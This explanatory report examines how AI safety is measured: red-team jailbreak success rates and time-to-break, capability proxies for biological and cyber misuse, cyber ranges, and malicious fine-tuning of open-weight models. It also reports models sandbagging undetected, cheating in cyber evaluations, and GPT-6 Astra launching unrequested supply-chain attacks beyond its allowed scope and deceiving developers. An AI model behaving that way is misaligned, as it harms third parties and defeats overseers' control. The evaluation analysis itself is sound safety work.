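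If all three harmful replies under each disguise were to tasks GPT-4o had understood, it withheld help on 98 of the 101 tasks it understood under the first disguise and 13 of the 16 it understood under the second. The first result is good evidence that its safeguards work against that disguise. The second is weak evidence because GPT-4o did not understand most of the requests, so they did not test its safeguards. A later model that is better at reading the disguise might understand those requests and help.

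A model that understands a disguised task doesn't necessarily give harmful help with it. When Jiang and colleagues rewrote one set of disguised tasks in increasingly explicit English, the share that each of the six models understood rose by 15 to 41 percentage points, but the rate of harmful help didn't consistently rise or fall. Under another disguise, GPT-4o understood 94 percent of the tasks and gave harmful help with 52 percent.

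The measure depends on inferring understanding from the reply, which is difficult when the reply is a bare refusal. The rules for counting such refusals also differed between plain English and some of the disguises. Two Claude models returned only blocked or empty replies to encoded requests. These replies protect the public as long as the blocking stays in place, but they don't show what the models would have done without it, so the researchers recommend reporting them separately.

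### Hours and dollars as a measure of safeguards

By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. If its red team always succeeds eventually, its success rate will be the same against strong and weak safeguards, but the safeguards can still be compared by how long they take to break.

AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes by finding and applying a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI describes this as a fortyfold increase in effort and expects a novice would need far longer than its experts.

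The 40-fold difference in search time is good evidence that the second system was harder to break, but poor evidence of how much harder. If the two systems were equally hard to break and an expert had the same chance of success in every minute of searching, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first only about one time in 41. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but with only one timing per system, the true ratio could be far from 40.

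Other timings suggest that red-teamers can still break strong safeguards within a working day. AISI's team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of that team puts the time to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse at about five hours. That figure can't be applied to the whole model, because AISI finds that safeguards against other kinds of harmful request are often much easier to break, partly since some companies build monitors only for particular hazards.

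More capable models aren't reliably better at resisting attacks. In data from a public competition, AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. It attributes the improvements mainly to companies' work on safeguards. A company that releases a more capable model without more work on its safeguards may therefore make dangerous help easier to get.

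Hours of expert time measure how hard it is to discover an attack, not how hard it is to use one. The 10-minute result shows how large the difference can be, because someone else had already discovered the weakness. Once an attack that took seven hours to find becomes public, the next person may need only minutes to use it, until the company fixes the weakness.

FAR.AI's dollar figures are similarly limited because they estimate the cost of finding a jailbreak by random search, and an attacker with expert judgment would probably need far fewer attempts. Timm and colleagues found that other ways of estimating the cost changed the amounts but not the ranking of the models, so the ranking is more reliable than the amounts.

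### Cisco's 88 percent

In July 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* described how researchers at the technology company Cisco steered chatbots into giving information about biological weapons within five turns of conversation. The article then gave a range of attack success rates, from 8 to 88 percent for 15 models, which a reader could easily take to mean that some leading model gives bioweapon help 88 percent of the time. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon* described the same five-turn test, which the Wall Street Journal had first reported, but gave no success rate for it.

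The range probably comes from a different test. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which had come out in May, gives Cisco's results for 15 models from the same five companies, with success rates from 7.89 to 88.30 percent in multi-turn conversations. The harms it lists include murder, bomb threats and branded content, but not biological weapons. Most categories had only about five attacks per model, so a bioweapons category of that size would have been too small to give a reliable success rate for any one model.

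The 88.30 percent rate was for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. With reasoning on, the model's rate was 43.47 percent. The median of the 15 results was 16.2 percent, so the headline figure is far from typical.

An attack counted as a success if Cisco's testing system had recorded that it achieved its objective. Conley and Chang didn't recheck these verdicts or give error rates for them. Many of their prompts were chosen for their difficulty, and the models ran without the extra filters that a finished product may have. Conley and Chang warn that the results are neither a true rate of harm nor an estimate of how often such failures happen in real use.

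Their comparison between single prompts and longer conversations needs similar care. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 2.74 percent for single prompts to 24.68 percent for conversations, which fits the idea that persistence helps attackers. But the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite was almost 35 percentage points lower in conversations. An attacker who has several turns can always stop after the first, so extra turns shouldn't make the same goal harder to reach. The two tests probably also differed in their goals, prompts or scoring, and the increase for GPT-5.4 may partly reflect those differences.

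The five-turn test is still evidence that persistent users can get some sensitive biological information from these chatbots, but neither the test nor the 88 percent figure shows how often they succeed. The strongest result in the May report is for Grok 4.1 Fast, where changing one setting halved the success rate in otherwise identical tests.

### Finding faults without measuring a rate

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues argued that the term "red-teaming" covered activities that varied so much in kind, goals and reporting that presenting it as an answer to every AI risk came close to security theater. Readers told only that a model "underwent red-teaming" don't know who attacked it, for how long or with what success, so they can't conclude that the model is safe.

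Supporters of red-teaming can reply that it is useful even if it provides no assurance. Chouldechova and colleagues do not extend their criticism to red-teaming that aims to find examples of bad behavior, including unforeseen kinds, rather than to measure a rate. A developer can fix a fault without knowing how common it is. AISI reports that its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. In The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), the MIT geneticist Kevin Esvelt, who has consulted for OpenAI and Anthropic, says the companies can't fix problems that no expert has warned them about.

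Finding and fixing faults is a good reason to run adversarial campaigns, but it doesn't establish that a system is safe. A developer who has fixed 25 faults may have five left or 500. A fix may also block only the exact attack the testers reported. Relman said the company whose chatbot he tested added safeguards afterward, but he considered them insufficient.

Developers can roughly estimate how many faults remain by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 faults are found by both. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. If they had only one fault in common, the estimated total would be about 300. These estimates will usually be too low, because both teams tend to find the easy faults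 first.

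## Tests of dangerous knowledge and skill

Red-teaming can show that a model's safeguards fail, but the answers the model then gives may be useless. The only direct test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon is to build one with its help. Capability evaluations avoid this by using proxies, which are safe questions or tasks that require the same knowledge or skill as a step in the dangerous act.

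### Choosing a proxy

Testers start from a threat model and split the dangerous act into steps. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o for help with biological weapons, it used five steps: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Testers then write proxy questions for each step and give them to both the model and human experts, whose score is the baseline for judging the model's.

Suppose testers want to know whether a model could help a beginner restore an antique clock, but have no clock to risk. The beginner would have to choose a clock, find parts, take it apart, work out what is wrong and put it back together. For the diagnosis step, the testers write 20 questions, each with a photograph. One describes a pendulum clock that runs all day on the workbench but stops within an hour on the mantelpiece, and asks what to check first. The answer is whether the mantelpiece is level.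 Ten professional clock repairers get an average of 11 questions right, and the model gets 15.

This result is good evidence that the model can diagnose a fault from a good description. But a repairer wrote the descriptions and had already noticed which details mattered. A beginner might say only that the clock keeps stopping. The result is also not evidence about the other four steps, or about whether a beginner can handle small screws.

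"Better than experts" means better than the particular experts who were tested, under the conditions they worked in. Repairers who specialize in wristwatches would probably score lower, as would repairers who had one minute per question and no reference books.

### Written tests in biology and chemistry

Two early question sets, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) and LAB-Bench, date from 2024. WMDP contains four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, so that publishing them would be safe. LAB-Bench tests research skills, such as reading figures and working with DNA sequences. One part, ProtocolQA, tests how to correct a faulty laboratory procedure. In early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored about 44 percent on ProtocolQA, below an expert baseline of 54 percent.

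The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers knowledge that a competent virologist needs but that is hard to find in books or on the web. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The model gets credit only if it selects exactly the correct statements from a list. With five statements, a random guess would succeed one time in 32, compared with one time in four on WMDP.

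OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent on this test in 2025. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to match their specialties, and o3 scored higher than 94 percent of them. This showed that a model anyone could use could provide practical knowledge that many specialists lacked or couldn't find quickly. It was also evidence that models can provide knowledge that isn't in textbooks.

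The strict scoring turns a moderate difference in knowledge into a large difference in scores, so the result did not show that o3 knew twice as much as the virologists. Suppose every question had five statements, all of which had to be judged correctly, and a person's chance of judging each one correctly didn't depend on the others. Someone who judged 74 percent of statements correctly would get 22 percent of questions right, because 0.74^5 is about 0.22. Someone who judged 85 percent correctly would get 44 percent.

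The test did not show that o3 could guide a novice through an experiment. The model still got more than half the questions wrong, and a novice can't tell which answers to trust. Experts had also chosen what to photograph and describe. Trials with human participants are needed to find out whether test scores predict performance in a laboratory.

Major laboratories now share the Virology Capabilities Test through the Frontier Model Forum, and scores have continued to rise. TakeOverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48 percent, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio has since added tests of molecular biology and human pathology.

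Refusals make some of these scores hard to interpret. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused to answer 35 to 90 percent of the questions in its molecular biology and pathology tests, so it corrects its scores for refusals. If a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 24 of the other 40 right, its raw score is 24 percent and its corrected score is 60 percent. But the corrected score is too high if the refused questions were the hardest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also tested a "railfree" version, which had no filters and had not learned to refuse.

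### Scoring knowledge, refusal and usefulness separately

A knowledge test can't show whether a model will share what it knows or whether its answers would be useful. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure knowledge, resistance to misuse and usefulness in 12 commercial models released between March 2023 and August 2026. They tested knowledge with 3,773 four-choice questions, and resistance to misuse with 298 conversations in which an automated attacker applied pressure for five rounds. To measure usefulness, they sent 200 open-ended requests and had a judge model score any answer out of 100, based on how complete and practical it was, how easily someone could get the resources it called for, and how far it went beyond public sources.

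The knowledge score takes the difficulty of each question into account. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the assumed chance of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

The 0.25 is the chance of guessing correctly. When ability equals difficulty, the formula gives a 62.5 percent chance of a correct answer, and when difficulty is two units above ability, it gives about 34 percent. Jin and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from how many of the 12 models answered it correctly, then found the ability that best fitted each model's answers.

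Most of the questions test ordinary science, and only 304 concern a specific hazard. The models ranked in nearly the same order on those 304 as on the full set, although their accuracy was up to 7.3 percentage points lower. This supports using the full set to rank models on chemistry, but gives little support for using it to rank them on biology, because 265 of the 304 are chemistry questions.

Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical knowledge scores, but Claude Opus 4 scored 89.9 out of 100 for resistance to misuse and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.2. Much of this gap came from empty replies, which FUSE counts as refusals. Claude Opus 4 returned nothing in 68 percent of turns, probably because a filter outside the model blocked the reply. In the 76 conversations without empty replies, it scored 69.4. These conversations may not be typical, but they suggest that the model itself resisted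 only somewhat better than DeepSeek-V3.

Empty replies also affect FUSE's measure of expected harm, which multiplies the share of requests answered by the average usefulness of the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 82 percent of requests with an average usefulness of 78, for an expected harm of 64. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo answered every request, so its average usefulness and expected harm were both 70. If FUSE counted only visible refusals and not empty replies, Claude Opus 4.8's expected harm would be 77, and it would rank as the more dangerous of the two.

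The usefulness score is the least convincing of the three. All 12 models scored between 69 and 78, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered only 44 percent of the chemistry questions correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A score that measured real help to an attacker should separate that model from its successors by more than a few points. Of the 200 requests, 71 were about chemical safety, so some high scores may be for good answers to reasonable questions. Three human experts scored a sample of 50 answers an average of 18.4 points lower than the judge, though they ranked the answers in a roughly similar order. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

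### What passing and failing can establish

If a model fails a proxy test that is easier than a step required for a dangerous act, it probably can't provide the help an attacker would need. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of danger, because the real step is harder and the attacker still has to complete all the others.

Suppose 95 percent of models that can do the real step pass the proxy, and so do 50 percent of models that can't. A model that lacks the ability is then ten times as likely to fail as one that has it (50 percent against 5 percent), but a model that has the ability is only 1.9 times as likely to pass as one that lacks it. A regulator who started at even odds would put the chance that the model has the ability at 9 percent after a failure and 66 percent after a pass.

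A failure is this informative only if the testers drew out the model's full ability. If they did this poorly, perhaps 40 percent of able models and 60 percent of unable ones would fail, so a failure would be only 1.5 times as likely from an unable model as from an able one. Testers usually limit how much computing an agent can use, and AISI found that raising the limit changed both the measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve. An agent that needs 15 hours for a task will fail if the test stops it after two. Further training can also reveal hidden ability.

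A model might also fail a test deliberately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to underperform on tests, could do so without the company's monitors noticing. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being instructed to, but it makes failing a test weaker evidence of inability for such a model than for an older one.

A model's failure at one necessary step can be enough to rule out a danger, but only for users who couldn't do that step themselves. For example, failure at laboratory troubleshooting is little evidence that a model is harmless in the hands of trained virologists, who can troubleshoot on their own and may need help only with other steps.

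A model can score almost perfectly on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity without much skill at hacking. In a small cybersecurity test in FUSE, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two other models each scored at least 98.7 percent on 75 public multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023, when models succeeded at fewer than 9 percent of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

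A model may also pass by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test environment instead of solving the task. AISI found that every model it checked for this tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, and that asking the models about it didn't reliably reveal the cheating. Testers who look only at the final result can therefore credit a model with an ability it didn't use.

The best way to establish that a model has a dangerous ability is to watch the model use it. Testers can do this in cybersecurity because they can attack their own copy of the target. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company classed Astra as having "critical" cyber capability after the model had, among other things, built a complete attack that escaped a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. Nobody can demonstrate a pathogen in a similar way, so evidence about biological weapons has to be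 more indirect.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Many early cyber tests were capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver exploits a weakness in a program to find a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes these puzzles as unrealistic and too simple for testing advanced AI, with little of the monitoring that real defenders use. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to work its way through.

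One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that in May a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model finished it in 6 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10.

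Later in the year, AISI tested two OpenAI models on a harder range called Zero Energy. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the success rate on each range, calculated by the standard exact method.

| Model | Range | Successful attempts | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
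| Claude Mythos Preview, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

These results show that each model can complete the range, but they are poor evidence of how often it would. The rise from 3 to 6 successes may be due to chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable and the nine successes were divided between them at random, a gap of three or more would occur about 37 percent of the time.

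Small differences in reliability can also cause large differences in completion rates. Suppose an agent has one chance at each of 32 steps and the same chance of success every time. If it succeeded at 90 percent of steps, it would finish only about 3 percent of its attempts, and a ten-attempt test would probably record no successes. At 96.3 percent, it would finish 30 percent of its attempts, and at 98.4 percent, it would finish 60 percent. Real agents can retry some steps, so this is a simplification, but it helps explain how a model can go from never finishing to finishing often without becoming much more skilled.

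Ten failures would not be very reassuring either. An agent with a 26 percent success rate fails ten times in a row about 5 percent of the time, and that success rate would be enough for an attacker who can make several attempts.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI told the agents to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no further guidance. The agents ran experiments, built their own tools and found their own ways in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time.

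The result doesn't show that these models could break into a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. One important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the agents access to internal systems from the start, though not login credentials. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the researchers describing this as "a position of assumed compromise".

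AISI thinks that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could also improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. The test supports that judgment only indirectly, because the judgment is about real networks, many of which are less secure than the simulated one.

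### When every model passes

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. If 99 percent of models with a dangerous ability pass and 98 percent of models without it also pass, a pass is almost no evidence either way. A failure would still suggest that a model lacked something it would need to be dangerous, but hardly any new model fails, so the developer can no longer use the test to rule the danger out.

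Models can saturate a test quickly. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A model solved it the first time AISI used it. The range can still distinguish weaker models from the two Astra models, but both Astra models have a success rate of 100 percent. Testers can still use the range to compare those two if they also record time and cost.

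Tests of different skills saturate at different times. In September 2026, the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on short tasks that each need a particular skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 100 percent for attacking simulated networks, 100 percent for finding and exploiting software flaws, and 52 percent for avoiding detection. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94, 85 and 51 percent. Only the detection tasks still leave room to measure improvement. A developer could use them to argue that a stealthy attack remains difficult, but the argument would be weak with a success rate of 52 percent.

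Irregular also found that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, but Astra solved Zero Energy, which AISI calls a hardened network, every time. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and AISI's range had some protections switched off. But reading only one of them would give a misleading impression of what Astra can do.

Once models score near the maximum on the available tests, a developer can build harder ones, run an expensive study with human participants, or assume that the model has the dangerous ability and rely on safeguards. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* summarizes an argument by Jasper Götting of SecureBio, who ranks capability tests as evidence above reasoning from first principles but below studies of real-world uplift. Those studies cost millions and can be out of date as soon as the next model appears. Götting also argues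 that missing a real biological danger does far more harm than a false alarm, which is a good reason to assume the ability is present while waiting for better evidence.

### Attacks that nobody requested

A capability test measures whether a model can do what the tester asks. In September 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had also carried out attacks that nobody had asked for. The model was doing a security test in a simulation, with instructions about which systems it could attack. In 29.2 percent of runs, it completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside those limits, putting malicious code into software that other people use. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

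Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI changed the instructions to explicitly limit the test to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed supply chain attacks. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

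The difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is probably not due to chance. If AISI ran both models the same number of times, the smallest number of runs per model that gives both percentages is 48, with Astra completing 14 attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol completing 3. Two models equally likely to complete an attack would produce a gap that large less than 1 percent of the time. But completing an attack requires both the willingness to start it and the skill to finish it. Astra is the more skilled model, so the figures can't show how much of the difference is due to a greater willingness to break the rules.

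Even a large set of dangerous requests would not reveal this behavior, because the user's request was legitimate. A judge who checked only whether the agent had completed its task would also miss it. To detect it, testers have to give agents ordinary work and compare everything the agents do with what they were allowed to do.

AISI says the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI still considers it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation. Another model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had already pursued a supply-chain attack during a routine AISI cyber evaluation in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI later published an analysis of why Mythos 5 did so.

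## Testing a model with its safeguards removed

A capability test cannot measure how well a model would do on questions it refuses to answer. A model that gets 24 of 100 questions right and refuses 60 might have scored anywhere from 24 to 84 percent without the refusals. For a model that refuses every question, the range is 0 to 100 percent.

SaferAI, a nonprofit, ran into this problem in 2026 when it compared Claude Opus 4.7 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and run or modify it themselves. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyber or biology tasks. The refusals are good evidence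 that Claude Opus 4.7's safeguards stop people who simply ask, but they don't show how well it can hack. The article also places GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, but the unfinished test can't support the cyber half of that comparison.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures capability and safeguards separately. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) takes the capability scores for closed American models from versions with their outside filters off, and the safeguard scores from versions with the filters on. In one capability test, ExploitBench, the model must turn known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks. GLM-5.2 achieved 21.4 percent of the possible goals, compared with 38.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5. But in the safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten ExploitBench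 tasks. An attacker might therefore get more help from GLM-5.2 than from a more capable model that refuses.

GLM-5.2 did refuse most of another 30 cyber requests, which openly stated a malicious purpose. So its lack of refusals in SaferAI's comparison may be partly due to how SaferAI worded the tasks.

### What each version adds

Evaluators remove several kinds of obstacle, and each removal answers a different question about what a model could do.

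| Version tested | What it adds to the estimate of capability |
|---|---|
| Outside filters off | Help that the filters would have blocked, though the model may still refuse |
| Trained without refusals | Help that the model is able to give but has learned to decline |
| Tools added | What the model can do with a web browser, a command line or other software |
| Further training on the hazardous subject | What someone with data, skill and computing power could add to the model |

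CAISI removed only the filters. The models' trained refusals stayed active, so its capability scores for the closed models may still be too low.

Testers who don't have a version of the model without refusals sometimes use jailbreaks instead, but a jailbreak can make the answers worse. CAISI found that the most effective public jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in GLM-5.2's replies to malicious cyber requests. A low score from a jailbroken model may therefore be partly due to the jailbreak. Training a model not to refuse can also damage it, so testers need to check that its scores on harmless questions haven't fallen.

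### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that other developers had estimated the harm from open-weight models by reporting how often the released version refused, but an attacker doesn't have to use that version.

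Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more. This adversary couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. They called this malicious fine-tuning and applied it to biology and cybersecurity. They left out the third risk OpenAI tracks, AI systems that improve themselves, because they considered gpt-oss far from dangerous in that respect.

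For biology, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to stop refusing, to search the web better and to answer specialist questions. One test consists of long-answer questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused every question. The fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent.

The fine-tuned model still scored below the expert baseline on ProtocolQA. The table compares it with a version of OpenAI's o3 that didn't refuse and with three models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

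| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Significantly higher than all three |

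On four further tests from SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser.

In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles and tested it on professional-level ones. Its score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The released gpt-oss had never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from weaknesses in general skills that OpenAI had already trained extensively. For example, it gave up too soon or wasted time on slow commands.

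In these results, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold. For biology, that threshold means giving novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats. The fine-tuned model was also only slightly better, if at all, than models already available for download. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk, or the risk the release would add to what already existed, was small, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

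### How far the argument from marginal risk goes

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models they compared it with, which would probably have scored higher with the same treatment. The measured gap therefore probably overstates gpt-oss's lead, which strengthens the evidence that the lead is small.

TroubleshootingBench is an exception, and it deserves more weight than any of the other three tests. It uses procedures that experts had carried out themselves and that aren't online, and it tests whether a model can identify what went wrong when a step fails. That is closer to the help a novice in a laboratory would need than answering questions about published facts. Even the original gpt-oss did significantly better on it than the other open-weight models. Fine-tuning the other models might have closed this gap, but nobody tested that.

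The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. OpenAI could monitor o3's users and close their accounts, but it can't monitor or cut off people who run gpt-oss on their own computers. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most that an attacker might get by jailbreaking the public version. If o3's safeguards usually worked, attackers were getting much less than this from o3, and the comparison understates how much gpt-oss added to what they already had.

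The finding that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 is also reassuring only if o3 really was below the threshold. o3 had outscored 94 percent of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the four tests on which gpt-oss roughly matched it on average. OpenAI could still be right that o3 wouldn't help a novice much, but these scores alone aren't enough to show that.

The argument's main weakness is that it depends on which models are already public. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 points on some test, and the best public model scores 40. Ten developers then release models in turn, each scoring 2 points higher than the last. If the margin of error is 3 points, every developer can truthfully report no clear advance over existing models, even though the tenth model is dangerous. Wallace and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well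 as marginal risk.

Public models have improved quickly since then. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would delay releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks while it strengthened safety and security controls. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so these figures need independent confirmation.

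If they are right, a developer who releases a similarly capable model now can claim that it adds little risk, even though the same model would have been far more capable than any model available for download in August 2025. A published model can't be withdrawn, so each release makes the next one easier to justify.

### What developers of open-weight models report

OpenAI's test was unusual. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argued that most evaluation practices were designed for closed models and overlook the particular risks of open-weight ones. They proposed "proportional evaluation" approaches to address those risks and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the review's criteria, and most met none.

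Other work treats testing modified versions of a model as a minimum. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider the harm the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says developers should consider the full range of modified versions others might make. Yet *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no such tests. A developer may have run tests without publishing them, but unpublished results don't help anyone else judge the model.

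These tests matter because removing an open-weight model's safeguards is cheap. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, and her team tested several open-weight models and found that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". The models were also comparable in capability to leading closed models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) puts the computing cost at a few hundred dollars. If a model has an open license and weak protection, a high refusal rate therefore applies only when users leave the safeguards in place.

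Guerra adds that getting information from a model is one small step toward an attack. The attacker still has to obtain materials, make and test the biological agent, and release it.

### Under-elicitation

Under-elicitation means that testers fail to bring out a model's full capability, so their best score is only a lower bound on what it can do. The model may be underperforming on purpose, but ordinary choices about prompts, tools and computing budgets can have the same effect.

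Even a small change to the prompt can affect a model's scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems, it used a prompt recommended by Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answer but contained no mathematics. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without that prompt. CAISI also notes that its scores on one software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and computing budgets.

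Specialized software may matter more. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents divide up the work of finding and reproducing software flaws. Using GLM-5.2, the system solved 1,278 of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks, or 84.8 percent. Axios reports a score of 84.5 percent for the newer GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark. If the two tests were comparable, the software made up for the difference between the models, but Tencent and Z.ai may have used different setups.

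High scores with good tools on one kind of task don't always carry over to other kinds. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 didn't complete any of the long attack scenarios, although it often got through the early stages. This partial progress makes the score of zero harder to rely on, because better software might help the agent complete the remaining steps.

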